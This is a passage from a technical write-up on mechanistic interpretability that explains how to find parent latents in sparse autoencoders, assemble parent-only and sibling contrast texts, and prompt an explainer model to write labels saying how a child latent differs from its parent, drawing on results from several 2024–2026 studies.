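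Two systems from 2026 find hierarchies in images. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, train a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, so that it groups related features under broader ones. In one of their examples, features for trucks and jeeps both belong to a vehicle feature. To score a family, they represent each child by an average of the images that activate it, weighted by how active it is, and compare every pair of children:

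$$\mathrm{HMS} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{u<v} \cos(R_u, R_v)$$

Here $m$ is the number of children and $R_u$ is the average for child $u$. A high score means the children are alike, which is good evidence that they belong together but no evidence that they differ. A family of exact duplicates would score a perfect 1. With the model Qwen3-VL, the median family scored 1.000 on two of the four image collections, so in at least half of those families the children's average images were almost indistinguishable by this measure. Averages can hide real differences, but some of these children may have no difference to describe.

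Zhao and colleagues also changed the features' activity and asked four language models to judge whether the parent's concept appeared in the image description that Qwen3-VL wrote. Strengthening all the children together worked 71.0% of the time on average, and strengthening the best single child worked 59.9% of the time. A single child can therefore produce much of the parent's effect. This supports naming the shared part, but the judges were asked about the broad concept, so the result doesn't show what each child adds.

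*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) names features by matching them to a list of concepts prepared in advance. For images of kitchens, the list includes ingredients such as apples and varieties such as red apples. Each listed concept has a parent, so a feature can only get a name that belongs under its own parent. The method gives each name to the best-matching feature if its AUROC is above 0.7, and leaves unmatched features out of the evaluation. On the kitchen images, the average AUROC was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties.

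The parent limits which names are available, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a feature responds to the narrower concept. Suppose a fifth of all images contain an apple, half of those apples are red, and a feature responds equally to every apple. Its AUROC for "red apple" would be 0.94 over all the images, because most images without a red apple have no apple at all, but 0.5 among images with apples. A list also can't supply a difference that nobody thought of in advance, such as the drinks latent's response to words after "cup of".

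None of the scores reported for these four hierarchies measures whether a child's label separates its own examples from those that activate only the parent. The parts of a procedure for writing and checking such labels exist, but researchers have tested them separately. O'Neill and colleagues' prompt already has a place for negative examples, which could come from the parent and siblings. Zhong and colleagues' method can propose several distinguishing clauses and check them on further texts, and Delisle and Tan have shown how to choose hard negatives that don't activate the target latent. Good results for each part are a reason to combine them, but they don't show how well the combination works on child latents.

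## Choosing the relatives and the texts to contrast

Before writing a differential label, a researcher has to decide which latent is the parent, which latents are its other children, and whether the child is a narrower version of the parent. A wrong parent makes the shared part of the label false or too vague. It also fills the contrast set with texts that have little to do with the child, which give the explainer almost no information about what distinguishes the child from its relatives.

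### Finding the parent

The parent may be in a smaller autoencoder or in the same one as the child. To find it in a smaller one, researchers usually look for the latent with the most similar decoder direction, which takes little compute because it doesn't involve running the language model. This search always returns a latent, even when the child has no parent. Leask compared decoder directions in two GPT-2 autoencoders with 768 and 1,536 latents. Many latents in the larger one had a close match in the smaller one, but 657 did not, and the smaller autoencoder was noticeably worse at reconstructing activations where those 657 were active.

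No single cosine similarity cutoff separates parents from neighbours. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares autoencoders that differ only in their random initialization and finds that the average similarity between matched latents falls as the number of latents grows. O'Neill and colleagues saw the same trend between autoencoders of different sizes. A cutoff that works for small autoencoders may therefore reject real parents in large ones.

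*Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, includes a set made for studying feature splitting. The set comes in six sizes, from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, each double the previous one. A researcher can trace a child back through the intermediate sizes and stop at its closest ancestor.

The closest ancestor is better than a distant one because a very broad parent makes the within-parent test too easy. Suppose the parent of the appeals latent is a latent for formal prose. The formal-prose latent is active in 2,000 of every 10,000 contexts, including all those about legal proceedings. Of its 1,999 parent-only contexts, just 4 are about legal proceedings, so the label "Legal proceedings" would score 0.999, and the test would be almost as uninformative as one with random negatives.

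### Why firing together is not enough

Another way to find a parent is to check where the two latents are active. Coverage is the share of the child's active tokens on which the parent is also active:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of tokens on which both are active}}{\text{number of tokens on which the child is active}}$$

A child has a coverage of 1 if it is active only where its parent is active. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found that unrelated latents can also have a coverage of 1. They studied autoencoders with 24,576 latents, trained on one layer of GPT-2 small. One latent was active on 20% of tokens and had no meaning they could identify, yet it fully covered many narrower latents.

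Weak activity can also produce a false parent. A latent for times, such as "today" and "morning", covered a latent for Monday, which makes sense. It also covered a latent for political words, such as "Republican" and "Democrat", though it was only weakly active on those words. An explainer that took the time latent as the political latent's parent might write the false label "Time expressions that refer to political parties".

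Both examples come from the paper's new design, in which a latent can be active only when its assigned parent is. But Cao and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a Matryoshka autoencoder, where an unrelated pair had a coverage of 0.98.

They therefore add a reconstruction condition. For each child, they train a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates the tokens on which the child is active from all others. The probe's weights give a direction $d^*$, an estimate of how the language model represents the child's concept. If $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of the child and parent, the score is

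$$S = \min(d^* \cdot d_c,\; d^* \cdot d_p)$$

The score is high only if both directions help rebuild the child's concept. With the time latent as the parent, the Monday latent scored high and the political latent scored much lower. The meaningless latent scored poorly with all ten children that Cao and colleagues checked.

Comparing $d_p$ directly with $d_c$ would not work within one autoencoder, because the decoder adds the contributions of latents that are active on the same token. Training therefore pushes the child's direction towards what the parent leaves out. For pairs with a coverage of 1, the average similarity was only 0.044 in the new design and 0.060 in a standard one. Some of those pairs were probably unrelated, which would lower the average, but even good pairs can have quite different directions.

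The reconstruction condition isn't enough without coverage either. A latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the Monday probe slightly better than the time latent did. The prefix latent responds to some of the same tokens as the Monday latent, but Monday isn't a kind of number prefix.

Cao and colleagues support the condition mainly with cases they inspected and with the finding that pairs with higher coverage tend to meet it more often. Their design also produced far more pairs that met both conditions than other autoencoders did. This shows that the design works as intended, but not that every such pair is a real parent and child. The condition is still worth training a probe to check, because it catches mistakes that would put a false statement in the label.

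It also helps to know how unrelated pairs score. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested its measure of family structure by replacing the true children in each family with children from other families. Two versions of the measure gave clearly stronger results for the real families, but a third did not. A researcher could run the same test on coverage and the reconstruction score, and keep only pairs that do clearly better than the shuffled ones.

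### Narrower activity without a narrower meaning

A latent can be active on a subset of another latent's tokens without representing a subtype of the other's concept. For example, a latent for footnote numbers in court opinions might be active only where the legal-proceedings latent is. "Footnote numbers in court opinions" is a sensible label for it, with the law as the setting, but "legal proceedings that are footnote numbers" makes no sense because footnote numbers are not a category of legal proceedings.

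Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues suggest in *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) that such cases may be common. They trained autoencoders on two small language models at seven points in the models' training, and linked a broad latent to a narrower one in another layer when the broad latent was active on enough of the narrow one's tokens. They classified each link as taxonomic if the narrow latent is a kind of the broad one, or predictive if the broad latent only indicates contexts where the narrow one is likely to be active.

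They listed the eight tokens that activate each latent most strongly. They called a link taxonomic if the two latents' lists shared at least four tokens, and predictive otherwise. By this measure, 99.6% of the 916 links in a network built around 51 long-lasting latents were predictive, as were 95.2% of the 3,409 other links.

These percentages probably exaggerate the problem. A parent's list has only eight top tokens, so if its children have no top tokens in common, at most two of them can share four with the parent. In a family with eleven children, like the San Francisco latents, at least nine links would then count as predictive even if every child were a true kind of the parent. The average overlap in the network was 0.056, or less than half a token per link, but that isn't decisive, because the average for such a family could be at most 1/11, or about 0.09.

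The measure also ignores context. "Court" could be a top token for both a latent about jury selection and one about appeals, and two latents with very different top tokens could both be about the law. The study counted a latent as active only if it responded to at least 0.5% of sampled tokens, which excludes most narrow latents. Its links run between layers, while parents and children from feature splitting are in the same layer. The percentages therefore don't measure how often an ordinary child has an unsuitable parent.

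Stecher and colleagues examined one case closely, and it is better evidence that the problem is real. In this case, a broad latent responds to words that introduce a sentence, such as "Although", "If" and "However". They listed 19 latents below it and judged only three to be real specialisations. The others included one for past-tense verbs in stories and another for nouns such as "leader" and "partner".

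To check a parent, the researcher can give a scorer the parent's label and the child's examples with the active tokens marked, as in fuzzing. If the label describes the marked tokens, the child may be a narrower version of the parent. If it only describes the surrounding text, the researcher should look for another parent or write a label like the one for footnote numbers.

### What splitting and absorption do to the contrast texts

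*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) gives simple mathematical models of splitting and absorption. The two processes leave different texts available for a contrast.

In their model of splitting, the parent is in one autoencoder and the children are in another. The parent has direction $d$ and activation $z(x)$. The children have the same direction, and each takes over a separate part $A_i$ of the parent's inputs:

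$$h_i(x) = \begin{cases} z(x) & \text{if } x \in A_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each child has a coverage of 1, and every text that activates the parent but not that child activates one of the child's siblings. Contrast texts are therefore plentiful, but the researcher has to use the earlier autoencoder to find them, because the later one has no latent for the whole category.

Activation similarity measures how closely the activity of two latents matches across all texts, and it can still be low between a child and its parent. In this model, it is the square root of the child's share of the parent's total squared activation. If the appeals latent has a fifth of that total, its similarity to the parent is about 0.45, and a child with a hundredth would score only 0.1. A search by activation similarity would therefore tend to miss children with a small share, while a search by coverage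 would find them.

The split may not mean anything. Only one child is active at a time, with the parent's strength and direction, so every way of dividing the inputs gives the same reconstruction and total activity. The training loss described earlier would therefore not favour a meaningful division over an arbitrary one. Suvorikova and colleagues give an example in which one latent is active when $z$ is at most 2 and the other when it is above 2. The two latents have the same direction and differ only in activation strength. If legal proceedings split this way, one child might respond to brief mentions of a court and the other to detailed accounts of trials, and a label could state that difference. But the strength might also vary for no reason a reader could see.

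Real children usually have slightly different directions, which may reflect a difference in meaning. If two siblings' directions are almost identical, there may be no difference worth stating.

To illustrate absorption, Cao and colleagues describe a latent for female names that is active on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", which has its own latent. In the model by Suvorikova and colleagues, the Lily latent then represents both the name itself and the fact that it is female. If $d_{\text{gen}}$ and $d_{\text{sp}}$ are the directions for those two parts, and the general part is $c$ times as strong as the specific one, the Lily latent's direction is

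$$d_{\text{abs}} = \frac{d_{\text{sp}} + c\,d_{\text{gen}}}{\sqrt{1 + c^2}}$$

When $c$ is 1, this direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the general latent's direction. But the two latents are never active on the same token, so coverage is zero and a coverage-based search would reject the pair. A researcher who finds two latents with fairly similar directions and no shared activity should therefore consider absorption before calling them siblings.

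When one specific latent absorbs part of a general one, useful contrast texts remain. Every text with "Mary" or "Jane" but not "Lily" is parent-only, and the difference is easy to state. Contrast texts are harder to get when several specific latents absorb parts of the same general one. If the appeals, jury-selection and plea-bargain latents all did this, the general latent in that autoencoder would be active only on what was left, such as sentencing hearings, and its parent-only texts would contain no jurors or plea bargains. The researcher would have to collect the siblings' texts separately, or use a smaller autoencoder's parent latent that is still active on the whole range.

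Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for almost the opposite case, in which one latent for fruit replaces the latents for apples, bananas and pears. In their model, $\lambda$ is the penalty for each active latent and $\alpha$ is the size of the part that is specific to each fruit. The loss on a text with $k$ fruits is $\lambda k$ with separate latents and $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$ with the shared one. The shared latent gives a lower loss when $\lambda > \alpha^2 k/(k-1)$, which can't happen in a text with a single fruit. This kind of absorption leaves no child latents to label.

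### Three sets of contrast texts

Each contrast set can expose only certain mistakes, so a good comparison needs more than one set. The table shows sets for the appeals latent, with invented examples.

| Contrast set | Parent | Child | Example | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent-only texts | Active | Inactive | A judge sentences a driver for speeding | The label fits the whole parent |
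| Texts of each sibling | Usually active | Inactive | Lawyers question forty potential jurors | The label also fits that sibling |
| Near misses outside the parent | Inactive | Inactive | A footballer appeals against a suspension | The shared part is missing or too vague |

Parent-only texts often include the siblings' texts, but a random sample may contain too few of them. Suppose an eighth of the parent-only texts are about plea bargains. A sample of 100 parent-only negatives would then include about 12 or 13 of them, and a label that wrongly accepted every one but made no other mistakes would still score about 0.94. Testing the label on a separate set of texts for each sibling would make this failure obvious.

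Near misses from outside the parent test whether the label includes what the feature shares with its parent. "Someone asks a higher body to review a decision" distinguishes appeals from other legal proceedings, so it would do well on parent-only texts and siblings. But it would also fit the suspended footballer, and only a text from outside the parent can reveal that the label is too broad. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, found that negatives chosen for their similarity to the activating texts are better at exposing wrong labels, which are often too broad.

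### Building the sets

The first step is to run one large body of text through the language model and record the activity of the child, parent and siblings on every token. If the parent is in a smaller autoencoder, both autoencoders have to process the same text. At the invented rates, 64 million tokens would give 2 million contexts of 32 tokens. The child would activate in 200 of these, and another 800 would be parent-only.

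For whole-text tests, the researcher then checks the child's activation on every token of every negative, not only on the token where the parent is active, because the child might be active a few words later. EleutherAI skipped this check, which made its neighbour test hard to interpret. For a fuzzing test, the researcher needs to check only the marked tokens.

A sensible way to handle weak activations is to use a text as a positive only if the child's peak activation is above some cutoff, such as a tenth of its maximum, and as a negative only if the child is completely inactive. Texts in between go in neither set. The parent should also be above its own cutoff on parent-only texts. Otherwise, the set could fill up with cases like the political words that weakly activated the time latent.

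There is little evidence on how to treat weak activity. Cao and colleagues compared four ways of measuring coverage. The best counted each latent as active or inactive, regardless of strength, and the worst used activation strengths scaled by each latent's maximum. None of the four used a cutoff, so a researcher should try several cutoffs and see whether the chosen parent changes. Leaving out weak examples also makes the later test easier than real use, so it is worth recording how many texts the rule removes.

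If it removed 60 of the 200 texts that activate the child, the remaining 140 would be enough for the 40 examples that Paulo and colleagues give their explainer and the 100 positives they use for scoring. The next section discusses how to sample across activation strengths.

The positives and negatives should otherwise be as alike as possible. Suppose 70% of the child's texts come from law reports but only 20% of the parent-only texts do. A scorer given the label "Formal legal writing" could accept 70% of the positives and reject 80% of the negatives, for a score of 0.75, although the label doesn't mention appeals. If both sets had the same share of law reports, the label would score 0.5. The texts should also be the same length and have the active token in a similar position. Otherwise a scorer could do well from the format alone, like the rule in Chen's test.

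The child might respond to the formal style of law reports, which matching by type of document would hide. To check for this before matching the sets, the researcher can look at news stories about appeals and formal texts about other legal matters. If the child is active on the news stories and inactive on the formal texts, it probably isn't responding to style. Matching too closely on topic is also risky, because a search for the parent-only texts most like an appeal ruling will favour rulings that the child happened to miss, and it may be impossible to say how those differ from its positives.

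Finally, the researcher sets aside some texts for scoring before the explainer sees any. *Automated Interpretability* describes a sampler that divides each latent's contexts into one set for writing the label and another for testing it. Keeping each document entirely in one set is safer, because two passages from the same court opinion share names and phrases. If they landed in different sets, a label that mentions a particular defendant could do well on the test without describing appeals in general. Suvorikova and colleagues also treat the document as the unit when they estimate uncertainty, and found that a few rare documents with a large influence can make those estimates unreliable.

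The choice of text also matters. In a small model trained on children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point. The mismatch was 2.6% larger on stories about families than on stories about animals. They found no clear difference in three larger models, so the effect may often be small. Still, a parent that covers its child on general web text might not do so on legal documents, so the labeller should check coverage on the kind of text where people will use the label.

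### Searching by direction, label or text

Decoder directions, label embeddings and text embeddings can all suggest candidates for these sets, but each misses some of them. Decoder similarity is the best starting point for finding a parent in a smaller autoencoder. Within one autoencoder, it can miss the parent, because a parent and child that are active together may have very different decoder directions. It can also return latents that share no activity with the child, including siblings, absorbed latents and duplicates that split by strength. The researcher has to look at the latents' activity to tell them apart.

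Label embeddings, which Goodfire used, are a good way to decide which labels to rewrite first, since readers will confuse latents with nearly identical labels. But choosing a parent this way works poorly, because the embeddings depend on the stand-alone labels that the new labels are meant to correct.

EleutherAI's library uses text embeddings to find similar negatives. Embeddings are well suited to finding near misses that don't activate the parent, since looking at related latents wouldn't turn these up. They are less reliable for finding texts that activate only the parent, and weak when the difference between the two features isn't about meaning. For example, the embedding of a base64 string is probably little help in determining whether a latent responds to its letters or its digits.

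It is reasonable to first list possible parents by decoder similarity and coverage, then use the reconstruction score to remove unrelated ones. The parent-only and sibling texts then come from recorded activations, and the near misses come from a text search. Texts found by the search are still sorted into sets by their recorded activations.

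## Writing the prompt and fixing the form of the label

Once the texts are sorted, the explainer has to compare them, and an ordinary labelling prompt is poorly suited to that. Paulo and colleagues, for example, instruct the explainer to summarise shared patterns briefly instead of naming important words. A prompt for a differential label also needs texts from the latent's relatives and a separate place in the answer for the difference.

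### Building a prompt for the appeals latent

The prompt starts with 30 of the child's activating examples, with the active tokens marked. A prompt with only these examples would produce a stand-alone label.

The prompt then lists 20 parent-only texts and marks the tokens where the parent is active. Both groups need marks to identify which words the explainer should compare. For the base64 latents for letters and digits, the whole difference is in which tokens are marked.

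Twenty parent-only texts are enough to rule out most clauses that are too broad. If a clause is true of a share $q$ of all parent-only texts, the chance that $n$ random ones include no counterexample is $(1-q)^n$. A clause such as "involving a judge", which might be true of 85% of them, would almost certainly be ruled out. A clause that is true of 10% would get through about 12% of the time, but it does much less harm, because if it also fitted all the child's texts, its within-parent score would still be 0.95 with an ideal scorer.

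The last texts come from the two siblings, five from each. If an eighth of the parent-only texts are about plea bargains, a random sample of 20 would include two or three on average, but none about 7% of the time. Adding five from each sibling ensures that the explainer gets the closest alternatives.

That makes 60 examples of 32 tokens each, or 1,920 tokens, compared with 1,280 for the 40 examples that Paulo and colleagues use. In the invented sample of 64 million tokens, 140 of the child's texts remained after the weak ones were removed. Using 30 in the prompt leaves 100 for scoring and 10 spare. The prompt can leave out near misses from outside the parent, such as the footballer's appeal, because the shared part of the label should already exclude them.

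The answer form has three lines: what the child shares with its parent, how it differs, and which nearby cases the label should exclude. The exclusions help a reader, but it is better not to score them as part of the label. Suppose jury selection, plea bargains and sentencing make up 70% of the parent-only texts. The label "Legal proceedings other than jury selection, plea bargains and sentencing" would then score 0.85 without mentioning appeals.

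The prompt needs to allow the explainer to answer "no difference", because a model told to find a difference is likely to give one even when none exists. A researcher can test for this by splitting parent-only texts into two random groups and running the same prompt on them. If the explainer confidently names a difference between these groups too, its confidence about the child is little evidence that the child differs from its parent in the way the label describes.

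Here is a complete template. It is an illustration with invented texts, and only one text from each group appears.

```
Each text below has some words marked << like this >>.

GROUP A: 30 texts. A feature is active on the marked words.
A1. The panel <<overturned the conviction>>, finding that
    the trial judge had misdirected the jury.

GROUP B: 20 texts. A related feature is active on the marked
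words. The feature from group A is inactive in the whole text.
B1. The judge <<sentenced>> the driver to six months.

GROUPS C and D: 5 texts each, from two more related features.
The feature from group A is inactive in these texts too.
C1. Lawyers <<questioned>> forty potential <<jurors>>.
D1. She agreed to <<plead guilty>> to a lesser charge.

Find what is true of group A but not of the other groups.
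It may be the subject, the wording, the grammar, the words
just before the marks, or the marked words themselves.
Check your answer against every text.

Answer in this form:
SHARED: what group A has in common with group B
DIFFERENCE: what holds for group A only, in under 20 words
EXCLUDED: the closest cases in B, C and D that do not fit
EXCEPTIONS: the numbers of any texts that break the rule

If no difference holds for most of group A and fails for
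most of the other texts, write "none visible" under
DIFFERENCE. This is an acceptable answer.
```

A good answer would have "legal proceedings" on the shared line and "a party asks a higher court to review a lower court's decision" on the difference line. Together, the two lines form the label from the start of the example. The list of exceptions lets the researcher look up the numbered texts and check whether the rule fails on them.

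The template mentions wording and the words before the marks because some differences have little to do with subject matter, such as the drinks latent's dependence on "cup of" or "drank". An explainer told to summarise and to avoid listing words would probably miss such a difference.

### Which of the child's examples to show

The 30 child examples could be the strongest ones or come from the whole range of activation strengths. Paulo and colleagues tested this and several other choices on more than 500 latents. The table gives the median detection score for each version of their prompt. The standard version shows 40 examples from across the range, along with their activation strengths.

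| Version of the prompt | Median detection score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.74 |
| Strongest examples only | 0.72 |
| 10 examples | 0.71 |
| 20 examples | 0.72 |
| 60 examples | 0.73 |
| No activation strengths | 0.73 |
| Chain of thought | 0.73 |

All of these differences are small. With the standard prompt, the middle half of the labels scored between 0.63 and 0.85, so scores depended far more on the latent than on the prompt. The template leaves out activation strengths because omitting them barely lowered the scores, and because the strengths of a parent and a child aren't necessarily comparable.

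For a single latent, though, the choice of examples can matter a lot. The label for the "buffer" latent scored 0.74 on detection with the strongest examples and 0.93 with examples from the whole range. The food latent's label was clear and scored 0.89 with the strongest examples, but was muddled and scored 0.54 with the wider sample. In general, Paulo and colleagues found that the strongest examples give narrow labels, which are better at rejecting non-activating texts but miss more of the weakly activating ones. Examples from the whole range give broader labels, which are sometimes too broad to mean anything.

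Chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, made little difference in these tests. EleutherAI reported in its earlier write-up that chain of thought led to vaguer labels, because the explainer focused on irrelevant details.

These results are weak evidence about differential labels. The negatives were random, so the test favoured broad labels, which may explain part of the small advantage of sampling from the whole range. The explainer was also a 2024 model, Llama 3.1 70B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the same year, scored 0.75 with the same method, and labels written by a person scored 0.74. Since the person's labels did no better than a mid-sized model's, better labels may barely raise the score on this test.

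The result on chain of thought seems the least likely to carry over. The reasoning steps in that prompt were to list the marked words, look for shared features and form a hypothesis. They did not include checking the hypothesis against texts where the latent was inactive, which is most of the task in a differential prompt.

A newer experiment used a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, as both explainer and scorer. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write texts that strongly activate a given latent. For 512 latents of an autoencoder trained on Qwen3.6-27B, they compared labels based on 16 of these generated texts with labels based on 16 real ones.

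| Source of the 16 examples | Positives accepted | Negatives rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real texts | 71% | 91% | 0.81 |
| Generated texts | 38% | 99% | 0.68 |

The generated texts led to labels that were accurate but far too narrow. De Schamphelaere and colleagues think this is because the generated texts for a latent tend to resemble one another. When they picked the 16 most varied of 64 generated texts, the score rose only to 0.69. The real excerpts were also about twice as long in total, which may explain part of the gap. Half of the negatives in this test were near misses, texts on which the latent itself had some activity, but below the threshold at which it counts as active. These are a different kind of near miss from parent-only texts.

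When a researcher can find only ten activating texts for a rare child latent, running more real text through the model is slower but safer than generating examples. A generator might well produce thirty versions of the same overturned murder conviction, and the explainer would then write "Appeals against murder convictions".

A feature's strongest examples can also be outliers. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026), which labels autoencoder features for images, describes how a feature for pale, weakly stained tissue could respond most strongly to empty microscope slides. On tissue images, labels based on the strongest examples had an average F1 of 63.6%, compared with 69.9% for labels based on examples drawn at random from the top 60% of activations. For computer-generated faces, which have few such outliers, strong examples worked better than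 examples from a wide range of activations.

A differential prompt gives a further reason to use the whole range. The parent-only texts contradict a label that is too broad, so the vagueness that spoiled the food label is less of a danger. But contrast texts can't reveal that a label is too narrow. Only the child's own examples can, and only if they are varied enough. Suppose the strongest examples of the appeals latent are all petitions to the US Supreme Court. If the prompt used only those, "petitions to the US Supreme Court" would fit every one of them and none of the contrast texts, so nothing in the prompt would show that the label was too narrow.

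Delisle and Tan use a mixture that suits this purpose, with up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range, for a total of up to 30, the number in the template. The strongest examples make the pattern easier to see, and the rest show how far it extends. *DECODE* (2026), a study of why automated labelling fails, uses only the five from each quarter.

### Whether contrast examples improve the label

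Some published prompts include texts on which the latent is inactive. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which studies a relative of the sparse autoencoder, shows GPT-4o the ten tokens with the highest activation and 15 with none, each with five tokens of context on either side. But including such examples doesn't show that they help.

Meissen and colleagues tested this directly with images. They gave their explainer, GPT-4.1, images that activate a feature and, in most versions, a second group for contrast. The images came from collections of computer-generated faces, histopathology samples of head and neck cancer, and satellite photographs. For the faces, they repeated the test with a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. GPT-4.1 then used each label to classify up to 100 activating and 100 non-activating images that they had not given the explainer.

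The contrast images came from one of three sources. Random negatives were images with low activation. Nearest neighbours were real images chosen to resemble the positives in everything but the feature. Counterfactuals were pairs of generated images. To make a pair, the researchers moved the vision model's internal representation of an image along the feature's direction, once to a high value and once to a low one, and used an image generator to turn both versions into pictures. For a glasses feature, this ideally gives the same face with and without glasses.

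The table shows the average F1 of the labels, in percent. On these balanced sets, guessing would give about 50.

| Contrast images | Faces (GPT-4.1) | Faces (Qwen3) | Histopathology | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Nearest neighbours, by feature activity | 58.6 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Nearest neighbours, by image representation | 59.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
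| Counterfactuals | 67.2 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

Random contrast images helped with the faces and the satellite photographs, but their gain of 0.6 points on histopathology was too small to distinguish from noise. Counterfactuals were best for faces with GPT-4.1, by 1.3 points, but with Qwen3 they did worse than random images. On the other two collections, counterfactuals did worse than no contrast.

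Meissen and colleagues attribute this to the kind of concept. Many features in the face images are local, such as a hat or glasses, and an image generator can remove them without changing the rest. Features in tissue and satellite images are often global. Removing "open water", for example, means replacing the whole picture, and it isn't clear with what. The same may be true of text. A writer could turn an appeal into a first trial by changing a sentence or two, but a latent that responds to formal prose has no obvious counterfactual.

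The results for nearest neighbours are more worrying, because these images are the closest equivalent of parent-only texts. With GPT-4.1, using them as contrast gave worse labels than using no contrast on all three collections. Meissen and colleagues suggest that real images that differ only in the target concept are rare. If a neighbour differs in several ways, the explainer may pick the wrong difference.

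There are reasons to expect better results from parent-only texts. Meissen and colleagues define their neighbour search over the whole collection, without excluding images that activate the feature, so some of the "negatives" may have been positives. The procedure for parent-only texts rules this out by checking the child's activity on every token. The test images were also an ordinary sample, on which a label would have gained little by separating a feature from its closest relatives and lost a lot by being too narrow. Even so, the study suggests that similar negatives can make a label worse, so a contrastive prompt can't be assumed to beat a plain one without testing both.

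Running both prompts may still be worthwhile. Among 512 face features, random negatives and counterfactuals both produced a label with an F1 above 0.75 for 116 features, only counterfactuals did for 54, and only random negatives did for 60. Taking the better label for each feature raised the average to 72.1%. Part of that gain is luck, since the higher of two noisy scores tends to be too high. A researcher who chooses between a stand-alone and a differential label this way should therefore choose on one set of texts and report the score on another.

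The layout of the examples also mattered. For faces, GPT-4.1 scored 59.9% when it saw all the positives in one grid and all the negatives in another, and 56.1% when it saw separate images that alternated between positive and negative. For the other two collections, alternating images did better by 1.7 points. The template groups the examples because parent-only texts don't come in matched pairs, but there is no strong evidence for either layout with text.

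### How much to reveal about the relatives

The template includes the parent's texts but not its label. Including the label would save the explainer some work and make a family of labels easier to read, because the shared part would be worded the same way for every sibling. But any error in the parent's label would pass to every child. Suppose the parent is wrongly labelled "Criminal proceedings", and 40% of the child's texts are civil appeals. The child's label "Criminal proceedings in which a party asks a higher court to review a lower court's decision" would miss those texts and score 0.8 with an ideal scorer. The researcher would see only a low score and might waste time rewriting the clause that begins "in which", even though it is correct.

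A sensible compromise is to have the explainer write the shared part from the texts and then compare it with the parent's label. If they mean the same thing, the researcher can use the parent's wording for the whole family. If their meanings differ, one of them is probably wrong, and it is better to find out before labelling the other ten children.

The prompt can likewise show the siblings as raw texts or as their existing labels. A label takes about ten tokens, while five texts take 160. But stand-alone labels leave out the details that matter here. An explainer given only the label "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" for the drinks latent would look for a difference in subject and miss the role of the preceding words. Clio works from summaries of conversations, which makes sense when only the topic matters, but a summary would also remove the wording that some latents respond to.

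Labelling all the siblings in one prompt uses even fewer tokens. For the eleven San Francisco latents, 20 examples from each child and 20 texts that activate only the parent would take 7,680 tokens, compared with 21,120 for eleven separate prompts of the usual size. The explainer would also have examples from every child at once, so it could avoid giving two of them the same label. But it would have to keep track of twelve groups, and a bad set of texts for one child could distort the labels of the others. The prompt would also push the explainer to produce eleven differences, even if two of the latents were near duplicates.

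Labelling one child at a time is the better default for a small family. With ten siblings, five texts from each would fill 50 of the 60 places, so the researcher would have to use only one or two texts per sibling or include only the closest siblings. Either way, reading the finished labels side by side is worthwhile, because separate prompts can still produce two labels that mean the same thing.

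The groups can have informative names or neutral ones. If the names show that group A comes from a narrower version of group B, the explainer may describe a narrowing that isn't in the texts. Neutral names and a random order make it rely on the texts, but then it also has to describe what distinguishes the parent-only texts, which may have nothing in common except that they aren't about appeals. As a compromise, the template identifies the texts that activate the feature, as in the prompts of Meissen and colleagues, but describes the other features only as "related".

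No experiment on parent and child latents has settled any of these four choices. Testing each one takes little work, since it needs only a second version of the prompt and the same scoring texts.

### A fixed form for the label

The three-line answer leaves the wording inside each line free, but stricter forms limit the wording too. In July 2024, EleutherAI proposed a small grammar for labels, "Activates on X in the context of Y", where X is a token or a set of related tokens and the context is optional. Its example is a latent that activates on the token "pizza" in the context of "crust". EleutherAI hoped that a separate program could check such labels more reliably than free text, but presented this as an idea for future work and did not test it.

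The grammar is useful for child latents because it separates the words a latent responds to from their surroundings. A child can differ from its parent in either part. One of the base64 latents activates on digits in the context of base64 strings, while its parent responds to base64 in general, so the difference is in X, the digits. If the appeals latent is active on words such as "court" and "ruling", like its parent, but only in texts about appeals, the difference is in Y, the context. The grammar alone doesn't show which part is shared with the parent, so a differential label in this form would need to mark the shared part.

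*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) uses an even stricter form, lists of short word sequences in which some positions can match any word. A sequence such as "don't stop" can express exactly what the label "stop" leaves out, and a program can check it without a language model. But no reasonable list of sequences would cover all the ways to describe an appeal.

The best test of a fixed form comes from Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*. They designed a small language for labels after looking at thousands of features. It has three basic elements: a symbol matches an exact string, a lexeme matches all forms of a word, and a field matches anything in a category, so that the field "color" covers red and blue. A label can combine elements in sequence, offer alternatives, make an element optional, or restrict it to a context. The digit latent might become:

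`@{:context base64 strings:}([:field digit:])`

Boggust and colleagues compared this language with two ways of writing labels in plain English, using GPT-4o-mini as explainer and scorer. The table compares the language with the stronger of the two, a version of Paulo and colleagues' method. Detection is balanced accuracy with random negatives. Clarity measures how well texts written from the label activate the feature, compared with random texts.

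| Measure | Fixed language | Plain English |
|---|---|---|
| Median length, in characters | 41 | 139 |
| Identical label from a new sample of examples | 33.6% | 0% |
| Detection, GPT-2 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Detection, Gemma 2 (16,000 features) | 0.79 | 0.86 |
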